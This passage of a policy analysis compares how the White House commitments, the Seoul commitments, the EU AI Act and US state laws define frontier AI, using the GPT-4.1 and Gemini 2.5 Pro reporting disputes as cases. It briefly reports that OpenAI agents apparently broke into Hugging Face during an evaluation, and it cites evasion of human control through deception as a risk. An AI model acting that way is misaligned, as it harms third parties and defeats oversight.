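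It is less persuasive as a reason to publish nothing. Someone at OpenAI presumably concluded that GPT-4.1 was unlikely to reach a new threshold, and a page with that conclusion and the main supporting results would have taken little work. The framework also leaves out some risks. CyberScoop reports that the revised version no longer requires tests for persuasion before release, although the GPT-4.5 card had rated that risk medium. Fortune (2025) describes criticism of another new passage, on how OpenAI might respond if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That passage could make OpenAI's standards depend partly on its rivals' conduct.

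Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing. He thought it better for OpenAI to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it, but he wanted the company to say more clearly that it had backed away from an earlier one. Jurinčić's objection concerned business customers, many of whom he expected to adopt GPT-4.1 because OpenAI had promoted it as a kind of successor to GPT-4o, its most popular model among businesses.

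Senator Warner had raised the same concern about weaker but widely used models in 2023, and GPT-4.1 soon became widely used. OpenAI later published the results of a joint exercise in which it and Anthropic tested each other's models, and it listed GPT-4.1 among the four models powering ChatGPT at the time. The results gave the public some of the safety evidence missing in April, but only after the model was in wide use.

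## Gemini 2.5 Pro: an experimental release, and models used only inside a company

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025, about three weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4.1. OpenAI could argue that GPT-4.1 trailed the leading models, but Google was promoting Gemini 2.5 Pro as the leader. Google labelled the model "experimental" and published a safety report 22 days after making it available. Whether Google broke its promises depends largely on whether an experimental model open to the public counts as released or deployed.

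Google DeepMind's technology chief, Kavukcuoglu (2025), wrote in the launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It ranked first on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answers they prefer, and scored 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by hundreds of specialists. Epoch AI's 2026 table also marks it as a record-setter. The model was therefore more powerful than the industry frontier on either reading of the July White House clause, and it met the Seoul footnote's requirement to match or exceed the most advanced models.

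Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.8% on a test of software repairs, below the score reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That would put it outside the footnote only if a model had to match the best score on every test. Days after the launch, the newsletter Transformer concluded from Google's claims that the model was "clearly in scope" of the White House commitments.

### Who could use the experimental model

On a page for developers, Google said its experimental models were not for production use, meaning that businesses should not build finished products on them. It released these models to collect feedback and get its latest work to developers quickly. It could replace one without notice and did not guarantee that any would become a stable product. An earlier version of the page described the models as "available for all users".

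On the first day, developers could use Gemini 2.5 Pro in Google AI Studio, a website for testing models, and subscribers to the paid Gemini Advanced plan could use it in the Gemini app. Four days later, Google opened it to free users of the app too. Android Authority (2025) quotes Google's announcement, which said the company wanted to get its most intelligent model into more people's hands "asap".

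Google started charging developers on 4 April, when it announced a "public preview" in *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google makes its reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in public preview* (2025), developers could previously send up to 25 requests a day. Paying customers could now send up to 2,000 a minute, with no daily limit.

| Date in 2025 | Access to the model | Safety information from Google |
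|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Developers and paying subscribers, "experimental" | None |
| 29 March | All users of the Gemini app, "experimental" | None |
| 4 April | Paying developers, "preview" | None |
| 16 April | No change | First model card |
| 28 April | No change | 17-page update with specific test results |
| 6 May | New preview version | Card updated again on 9 May |
| 5 June | Another preview version, with a stable one due in about two weeks | No new document that day |
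| Late June | Stable version | Longer technical report |

### What Google published

On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) noted in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that no report had appeared.

Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, gave TechCrunch a fuller explanation on 3 April. According to TIME, she said the model had no safety report because it was an experimental release, although Google had already run safety tests. Google aimed to release such a model in a limited way, improve it with users' feedback, and publish a model card at the production launch. But by then the release was no longer very limited, since anyone with the Gemini app had been able to use the model for five days.

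Google published the first model card on 16 April, two months before the stable version. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, counted six pages, while TIME counted eight and called its section on safety tests brief. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that key results were missing, such as details of attempts to make the model produce instructions for biological weapons.

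In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report once per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available. It also promised regular reports on dangerous capabilities and said one was "coming soon". The 28 April update gave specific results. TIME reports that Google found significant improvements in areas including hacking but concluded that the model was not yet dangerous. Google mentioned outside testers without naming them. The introduction to the 9 May version no longer included the promise of regular reports on dangerous capabilities.

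Bankston suggested that the first model card might have been thin because Google had not finished its tests, or because it had adopted a policy of withholding results until a model reached all its users. The first explanation contradicts Google's statements that it tested the model before release, though outsiders had no results to check until late April. The second is hard to reconcile with the dates, because Google had opened the model to all users of the app on 29 March. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

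Publishing one detailed report per family can also leave people without that report when they are deciding whether to use an early version. Google replaced the March preview with a new version on 6 May, and developers who requested the old one automatically received the new one. Google released another version on 5 June. A technical report in late June could help people decide whether to use the stable model, but it was too late for anyone who had used the March version.

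### The parliamentarians' letter

On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 signatories from the British Parliament and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary. Press reports gave the number as 60.

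The signatories accused Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments and of "a troubling breach of trust". They objected that Google published no safety report with the March release and that the first model card gave little detail about outside tests. They also objected that Google had refused to tell journalists whether the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had taken part. They rejected the "experimental" label as an excuse, arguing that a frontier system that anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

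They asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, to set a timeline for publishing safety reports on all future models, and to name the government agencies and other outside testers involved in each release, with the dates of their tests.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson added that Google's models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo "rigorous safety checks" by AISI and other outside testers as part of development. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, also reports that the company defended its testing and reporting processes as transparent. In these statements, Google did not define deployment or give a timeline.

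Google told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that AISI had received it only after the release on 25 March. AISI therefore lacked access before deployment if the March release counts as deployment, but may well have had it if deployment means the stable version in June.

The letter's case under the Seoul text is weaker than it looks because the signatories joined the promise to assess risks "before deploying" a model to a passage about "independent third-party evaluators", which is a separate sentence in AGORA's copy. The first sentence requires a risk assessment before deployment, while the second calls for companies to consider results from outside evaluators, among others, "as appropriate". A company can therefore meet the Seoul promise with its own tests.

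The signatories relied mainly on paragraph VIII, in which companies promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing risks. Google could have complied by stating that AISI had not seen the model before March. It declined to answer journalists in April and did so in August. That is a poor way to keep a promise of transparency, but paragraph VIII sets no deadline, and a company could read it as requiring a general description of its process rather than a list of testers for each model.

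PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group was concerned about other companies too, but had focused on Google because DeepMind's London headquarters were nearby. OpenAI had published a safety report for its deep research tool 22 days after releasing the tool in February 2025. xAI, another Seoul signatory, had published none for Grok 4, released that July.

### Whether an open preview is a release or a deployment

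In the sixth White House commitment, companies promise reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Gemini 2.5 Pro meets each condition by Google's own description. In its change log for developers, Google wrote that it "released" a "public experimental" model on 25 March. The model was new, and Google called it its most intelligent, which implies that the release was significant. The commitments make no exception for models that might change later.

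The Seoul text uses "deploy" without defining it. In ordinary usage, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to users, and Google had done that by 29 March at the latest. The warning against production use does not change this, because it concerns reliability, which matters to businesses that need a model not to change suddenly. Someone seeking help with a weapon does not need a stable version and could ask a dangerous question even within the early limit of 25 requests a day.

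There is a reasonable case for treating some early releases more leniently, because a developer learns things from real users that it cannot learn from its own staff, and a small trial may reveal problems before they affect millions of people. If Google had invited 500 outside testers and could remove any of them, few people would have called that a public release, but opening the model to every user of a popular app is different. Being able to withdraw a model if something goes wrong does not set experimental models apart, because Google kept the weights on its own computers and can withdraw its finished products in the same way.

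Google has a better defence on timing. Neither the sixth White House commitment nor the Seoul text sets a date for publishing a report. Requiring the report on the day of release might also lead companies to rush their tests or write them up badly. A company could finish its tests before release and take another two or three weeks to prepare a full report.

However, the reports' purpose suggests that they are due while people are deciding whether and how to use a model. In the sixth commitment, the companies acknowledge that users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use. The White House introduction describes a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and that duty includes publishing the results of assessments. This passage comes before the numbered commitments, so it is weaker evidence of what the companies promised,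 but it supports the critics' view that a report should not come out weeks after the model.

On the wording alone, the "experimental" label does not excuse Google from reporting, but the lack of a deadline makes a breach hard to prove. If Google had finished its safety tests by 25 March, as Doshi said it had, it could have avoided much of the dispute with little effort by publishing a short summary that day and the detailed results later.

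### Models that stay inside the company

A company that never offers a model to the public has far fewer duties under the White House text. The table below assumes the model is capable enough to fall within both scope clauses.

| Who can use the model | White House red-teaming and report | White House weight security | Seoul risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet, as it is still in training | Not required | Required | "As appropriate" |
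| The developer's own staff | Not required | Required | Required, but perhaps not before use begins |
| A few invited outsiders | Probably not required | Required | Probably required before access |
| Anyone, under an "experimental" label | Required, with no deadline for the report | Required while the weights stay private | Required before access, on the ordinary meaning of "deploy" |

The third White House commitment requires companies to limit access to unreleased model weights to people who need them for their jobs, store the weights securely, and run a programme to detect insider threats. These measures protect the model from theft, but they do not require the company to find out what the model can do or to limit what its staff do with it.

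Two other White House commitments could apply to an in-house model, but they would have little effect. The fourth, on rewards for finding flaws, is not limited to released models, but outsiders cannot look for flaws in a system they cannot access. The second asks companies to join a forum for sharing information about new capabilities and emerging risks. A company might use the forum to warn others about an unreleased model, but the commitment does not require it to disclose any particular finding.

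The Seoul commitments cover more, including models used only inside a company, because the companies promised to "develop and deploy" their frontier models responsibly. When they assess a model's risks, they should consider the context in which they develop it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

It is less clear when a company must assess an in-house model. Suppose Larch has trained a model and wants its engineers to write code with it. If in-house use counts as deployment, Larch has to assess the risks before the engineers start. If "deploy" means only release to customers, the engineers could start before the assessment, though Larch would still have to do one at some point. The first reading fits the purpose better, because a model with access to a company's code and computers can do damage whether or not customers can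 use it. California's SB 53 later dealt with internal use explicitly.

The damage can also extend beyond the developer. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. Duties that begin with a public release come too late to prevent such harm, and guarding the weights does not prevent it either. The Seoul promise to assess risks during development is more relevant, if the assessment covers the tests themselves.

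Outsiders would still struggle to check whether a company had kept that promise. The Seoul text calls for public transparency about risk assessments whether or not the model has been released, but it allows companies to withhold sensitive commercial information when disclosing it would do harm out of proportion to the public benefit. The existence of an unreleased model may be a trade secret. Companies should still share the withheld details with trusted bodies such as their home government, "as appropriate". Google's home government is the United States, so the British parliamentarians could not have relied on this provision to learn about a model that Google kept in-house.

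## The EU AI Act: the most advanced models as a legal yardstick

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, wrote a comparison with the most advanced models into law. The Act places extra duties on any developer that offers a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" in the EU. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. The White House and Seoul texts contain similar promises, but the Act's duties are mandatory.

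### How a model enters the category

The category covers only general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Like the Seoul footnote, it excludes narrow systems such as the one that proposed thousands of poisons.

A general-purpose model belongs to the category if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64), as published in the online edition AI Act Documents, defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

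This definition alone doesn't specify which tests a developer should use or how close a result counts as a match, so the legislators added a compute threshold. Under *Article 51*, on the European Commission's website, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless the developer rebuts this.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the compute, the types of input and output, and the model's reach. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission could therefore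 designate a widely used model even if more capable ones exist, which partly addresses Senator Warner's objection to leaving out weaker models.

### One model through the procedure

Llama 3.1 405B is again a convenient test case because Meta published the figures behind its 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Suppose Larch plans to release an identical model in the EU at the end of 2026. The procedure it would follow comes from *Article 52* and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

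1. Before training starts, Larch estimates the compute from the planned number of parameters and tokens. The answer is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which triggers the presumption.
2. Larch notifies the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP. It cannot wait for the run to reach that point, which would happen after about 4.1 trillion of the 15.6 trillion tokens. It reports its estimate to two significant figures and explains its method.
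3. With the notification, Larch may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. It has to support this with evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results.
4. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments. Before a rejection, Larch can read a draft of the decision and respond. Its duties continue in the meantime.
5. If the Commission accepts, the extra duties end when Larch learns of the decision, though Larch must notify again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission rejects, the model stays in the category.

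Larch's best argument would be that its model does not match the most advanced ones. On Epoch AI's index, Llama 3.1 405B is more than thirteen points behind a model that Google released for download in April 2026. This argument would have been weak in July 2024, when Llama was close to the record, but it would be fairly strong by late 2026. However, Larch has the burden of proof, and the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the compute threshold. This model used almost four times the threshold amount.

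Larch could not leave the category by arguing that its filters make the model safe. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for leaving, because the developer must keep assessing and reducing the underlying risks. The same would apply to limits on access. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* discusses Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic restricted to vetted partners to reduce the risk of misuse. Under the Commission's approach, that restriction may help Anthropic meet its duties but does not remove them.

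This procedure would have changed the dispute over GPT-4.1, in which no one had the power to check OpenAI's claim that it was not a frontier model. Under the Act, the developer of a model above 10^25 FLOP has to make that claim to the Commission, with evidence, and carry out the extra duties until the Commission agrees. However, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 do not have to meet the new rules yet, because developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

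### Why the number is sufficient but not necessary

A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong in the systemic-risk category, but its developer can rebut the presumption. A model trained with less compute can also qualify if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models or if the Commission designates it.

Legislators had good reason to include both kinds of test. A developer can know a model's training compute in advance, but the European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The presumption applies to Llama 3.1 405B but not to Google's Gemma 3 27B, which scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index and, by Epoch's estimate, took less than a tenth of the compute to train.

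The duty to notify currently depends on compute alone. In its guidelines, the Commission treats the 10^25 FLOP threshold and a related rule for modified models as the only triggers until it adopts others. Suppose Larch finds a better training method and equals the leading models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Its model belongs to the category and carries the extra duties, but Larch must determine this itself, much as a Seoul signatory would. The Commission can still designate the model if it finds out about it.

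Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold, or add benchmarks, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It would do so through a delegated act, which it can adopt without proposing a new law. The Commission's earlier questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), describe 10^25 as the figure that the Act "initially" lays down.

The figure was still 10^25 in the version of the Act consolidated to 27 July 2026. The AI Omnibus, the first substantive amendment to the Act, entered into force that day. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus postponed many rules for high-risk uses of AI but left those for general-purpose models on their original timetable.

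An unchanged threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. More developers of middling models will then have to notify the Commission and argue that their models are exceptions, although the law treats successful rebuttals as exceptional. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the presumption would no longer apply to Larch, and its developer would not have to rebut it. But an efficient model that matches the leading models would then be even more likely to fall below the threshold.

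A direct measure of capability would reduce this problem. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest one in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre. According to the summary in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, they would select a diverse set of existing benchmarks and use principal components analysis, a statistical method that condenses many related scores into a few numbers. A model's position on the resulting scale would show how it compares with the most advanced models. The Commission would still have to decide how close to them a model must be to "match" them. The study does not represent the Commission's official position.

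### What the Commission settled in its guidelines

The White House left open whether the standard of comparison moves, but the European Commission has decided that it does. Its guidelines say that it does not consider high-impact capabilities to mean "a fixed level of capabilities". The Commission will compare every provider's model with the most advanced models at the time of notification.

However, a model does not seem to leave the category as soon as a rival overtakes it. A developer presents its arguments against classification with its notification, and Article 52 allows later reassessment only for models the Commission has designated. So an overtaken model above 10^25 FLOP would keep its duties, whereas GPT-4o stopped being frontier AI after about five weeks on the strict reading of the Seoul footnote.

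Under the guidelines, developers should count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the production of non-public synthetic training data. If a developer spends 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 10^24 on fine-tuning, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. Developers don't count compute spent on safety tests, on failed experiments, or on training a larger model from which they distil a smaller one.

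The Commission accepts a compute estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, the error is no more than 30% of the reported figure. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the real total was as high as 1.04 × 10^25, slightly above the threshold. The developer must keep monitoring its compute during training, which should catch some of these cases.

The Commission uses a lower figure to help identify general-purpose models. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or generate images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute. The figure is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP may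 be if it is unusually versatile.

| Training compute | Usual position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^23 FLOP | Not a general-purpose model, unless it is unusually versatile |
| More than 10^23, up to 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose, if it generates the listed kinds of content; documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose with systemic risk, unless the developer rebuts the presumption; the extra safety duties as well |

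Open-source developers can avoid some of the documentation duties in the middle row, but they lose that exemption if their model has systemic risk.

The Act's rules apply to a "provider", the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not users pay. The guidelines list examples of placing a model on the market, such as first offering it through an API, a download or a web chatbot. Google probably could not have kept a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro outside the Act by labelling it "experimental", because developers and subscribers could use it from the first day.

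The Commission also regards a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. If Larch's engineers spend eight months using their model to write software that Larch sells, the Commission could argue that the model was essential to the product. If they only use it to develop its successor, the case is less clear, because the Act excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market.

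A company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the change is significant. The guidelines set an indicative threshold, which is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. Microsoft's 2026 framework includes the same threshold for fine-tuned models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls the threshold high and says most fine-tuning will not reach it, and in the guidelines the Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet it.

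This protects small companies that adapt existing models. But someone can remove a model's safeguards with far less than a third of its original compute, and the compute test alone would not make that person a provider. The original developer does not have this exemption. Anything it does to the model after the main training run starts, before or after release, counts as work on the same model, and the developer must keep assessing the risks throughout.

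### The same words as Bletchley and Seoul

The Act's definition closely resembles the British and Seoul definitions of frontier AI.

| Text | Capabilities must "match or exceed" those |
|---|---|
| UK summit introduction, October 2023 | "present in today's most advanced models" |
| Seoul footnote, May 2024 | "present in the most advanced models" |
| AI Act, Article 3(64), June 2024 | "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models" |

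The word "recorded" may make a small difference, because it suggests capabilities that someone has measured, whereas a capability can be "present" in a model before anyone discovers it. The Act also compares models only with other models, while the Seoul footnote compares "models or systems" with models.

The Seoul text is unlikely to be the source of the Act's wording, because the definition was very probably already in place when the European Parliament voted for the Act on 13 March 2024. The Seoul announcement came later, about three weeks before the Act's date of 13 June. The British wording is a possible source because it was public in October 2023. An earlier draft of the Act, Algolia's *Article 52a*, already contains the term "high impact capabilities" and a presumption based on compute, but it is undated, so it does not show whether the legislators wrote the definition before or after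 Bletchley.

The shared wording is unlikely to be a coincidence. The EU may have borrowed it from the British government, the British government may have borrowed it from people working on the Act, or both may have used a common source. Without a dated first draft of Article 3(64), the reason for the similarity remains uncertain.

The legal consequences differ far more than the wording.

| | Seoul commitments | AI Act |
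|---|---|---|
| Number | None | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP |
| Who decides | Each signatory | The Commission, with the EU's Court of Justice as final interpreter |
| Deadline | None for deciding whether a model qualifies | Two weeks to notify |
| Disputes | No procedure | Arguments with the notification; reassessment of a designation at the earliest after six months |
| Public list of models | None | The Commission must publish one and keep it up to date |

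The Act shares one weakness with the Seoul footnote. It defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, even if the model could still help someone make a weapon. The Commission could still designate the model, but only if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. That may be possible for a popular model because of its reach, but it would be harder for a dangerous model with few users.

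### The scope of the Code of Practice

In July 2025 the Commission also published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts to help companies comply with the Act. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the same division. The code has no frontier definition of its own, so if the Commission changed the 10^25 threshold, the safety chapter would cover a different set of models.

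The code is voluntary, but the legal duties it covers apply whether or not a company signs. The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the code and may reduce fines for those that do. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way how they comply, and can expect more requests for information. A provider whose models have no systemic risk may also sign the safety chapter, and so commit to more than the law requires.

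### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a company to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A provider can also be fined for failing to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold.

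The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and says that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

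By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission had not named the companies, and a request does not mean it has found a breach.

Early coverage of these requests mentions no designation and no developer contesting a classification. This is weak evidence that neither has happened, because developers send their arguments to the Commission privately and the Commission must protect business secrets. The public list should eventually show which models are in the category, although the Commission may be able to leave some out to protect those secrets.

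## United States law: a fixed line of training compute

The state laws on frontier AI in the United States define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, however it ranks against its rivals. Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose model passes the compute threshold can still argue that it does not belong in the top category, but the state laws have no such procedure. The 10^26 figure first appeared in a presidential order three months after the July 2023 White House commitments.

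### Executive Order 14110

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defines a "dual-use foundation model" mainly by what the model can do. The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters and work in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still meets the definition if its developer adds safeguards.

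A company can apply this definition only by testing a model, and the government wanted reports while training was still under way. The order therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting. Until the Secretary did so, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. This lower threshold could have covered a specialised tool for designing viruses, which the Seoul footnote excludes.

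Companies had to tell the government about their training activities, protection of model weights and red-teaming results. The July commitments had also covered weights and red-teaming, but they were voluntary.

The order also resembled the July commitments in targeting models beyond those on the market. By Epoch AI's estimate, training GPT-4 took about a fifth of the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, and no known model had passed that threshold by October 2023. But a company could apply the order just by adding up its own computation, without knowing anything about GPT-4.

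President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later order in the Federal Register (2025) required officials to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under the revoked order. By then California had already written a bill based on the same number.

### How SB 1047 widened the threshold and then narrowed it

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of "covered models" to take safety measures. *SB 1047*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, describes a version that covered a model if it took more than 10^26 operations to train or could reasonably be expected to have "similar performance capabilities" on common benchmarks. The May 2024 text tied this comparison to 2024 by covering models that should perform at least as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations that year.

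This clause widened the bill, and would have brought more models under it every year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates a rate of algorithmic progress. At that rate, developers could match a mid-2024 model with about a tenth of the compute by the end of 2026, so the clause would now cover models trained with roughly 10^25 FLOP. The White House clause has the same effect if it is read as referring to a fixed date.

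MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that critics worried that many models might soon pass 10^26 operations, and that the performance clause might in time cover small models far less capable than the best. Wiener dropped the clause and added a second requirement. To be covered, a model had to pass 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million in compute.

At the time the floor made little difference. Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin’* (2024) put the cost of a 10^26 run at approximately $100 million, so nearly every model that met one condition met both. The floor would have mattered later, as computation became cheaper. A model was covered only if

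training compute > the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million ÷ price per operation)

By Foley & Lardner's figure, an operation cost about 10^-18 dollars in 2024. If the price halves, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 operations, and a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 is no longer covered. The final version would therefore have covered fewer models as chips improved, whereas the May version would have covered more as algorithms improved.

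According to Inside Global Tech, the cost floor was meant to exclude models from small companies. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold from January 2027, but not the cost floor, which would have risen with inflation. The bill also covered derivatives, including copies and fine-tuned versions of a covered model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*). In his veto message, he objected that it focused only on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

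### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

A year later Newsom signed a lighter bill, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which kept the same compute threshold. The law, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

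The law is less clear about a company that fine-tunes someone else's model. Illinois later adopted the same definition, and its *SB0315*, in the version that passed its first chamber, describes a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition. Suppose Hazel downloads Larch's model and adds a tiny amount of training. The resulting model's total training compute is above 10^26 operations, but Hazel used almost none of it. The better reading is that Hazel is not a frontier developer, since otherwise a student with one graphics card could become one. The EU avoids the problem with its one-third rule for modifications.

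SB 53 places its strictest duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and their reports on new models must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Smaller developers that train a model above the compute threshold, which could include a small university team, need only publish a much shorter report, with facts such as the model's intended uses.

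New York adopted the same definition after some changes. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates her signature on the amendment to 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The original act, like the final SB 1047, required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. It also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. According to Alston & Bird, a model distilled from a frontier model counted if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment removed both the cost floor and the coverage of distilled models. The amendment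 also replaced a test of compute spending with California's $500 million revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes this last change as narrowing the group of developers with additional duties.

Because the amendment removed the cost floor, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations stays covered however cheap computation becomes, but a distilled model is now covered only if its own training exceeds that threshold.

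Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the threshold definitions in Illinois and the other two states "materially identical". The Illinois law requires large developers to have a framework from January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| Text | Which models | Further condition | Position in December 2026 |
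|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Above 10^26; above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Interim figures, until the Commerce Department set others | Revoked |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Above 10^26, or expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024 | None | Superseded |
| SB 1047, final | Above 10^26 and above $100 million; derivatives | Compute figure adjustable from 2027 | Vetoed |
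| SB 53, California | Above 10^26, with fine-tuning counted | Strictest duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Above 10^26 and above $100 million; distilled models above $5 million | Duties for developers that had spent over $100 million on compute | Amended |
| RAISE Act, March 2026 | Above 10^26 | Strictest duties above $500 million in revenue | In effect from 1 January 2027 |
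| SB 315, Illinois | Above 10^26, with fine-tuning counted | Strictest duties above $500 million in revenue | Enacted; frameworks due from 2028 |

The differences are easier to see with four invented models. Assume that each performs at least as well as a 10^26 model of 2024.

| Model | SB 1047, May 2024 | SB 1047, final | RAISE Act, June 2025 | The three state laws now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP, for $300 million | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
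| 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, for $70 million after prices fall | Covered | Outside | Outside | Covered |
| 10^25 FLOP, for $8 million, distilled from the $300 million model | Covered | Outside | Covered | Outside |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP, for $25 million, with a better training method | Covered | Outside | Outside | Outside |

Only the abandoned May 2024 text covers all four models, because it is the only one that refers to performance. The enacted laws are broader than the final SB 1047 in one respect, since they set no minimum cost, but they cover neither of the efficient models.

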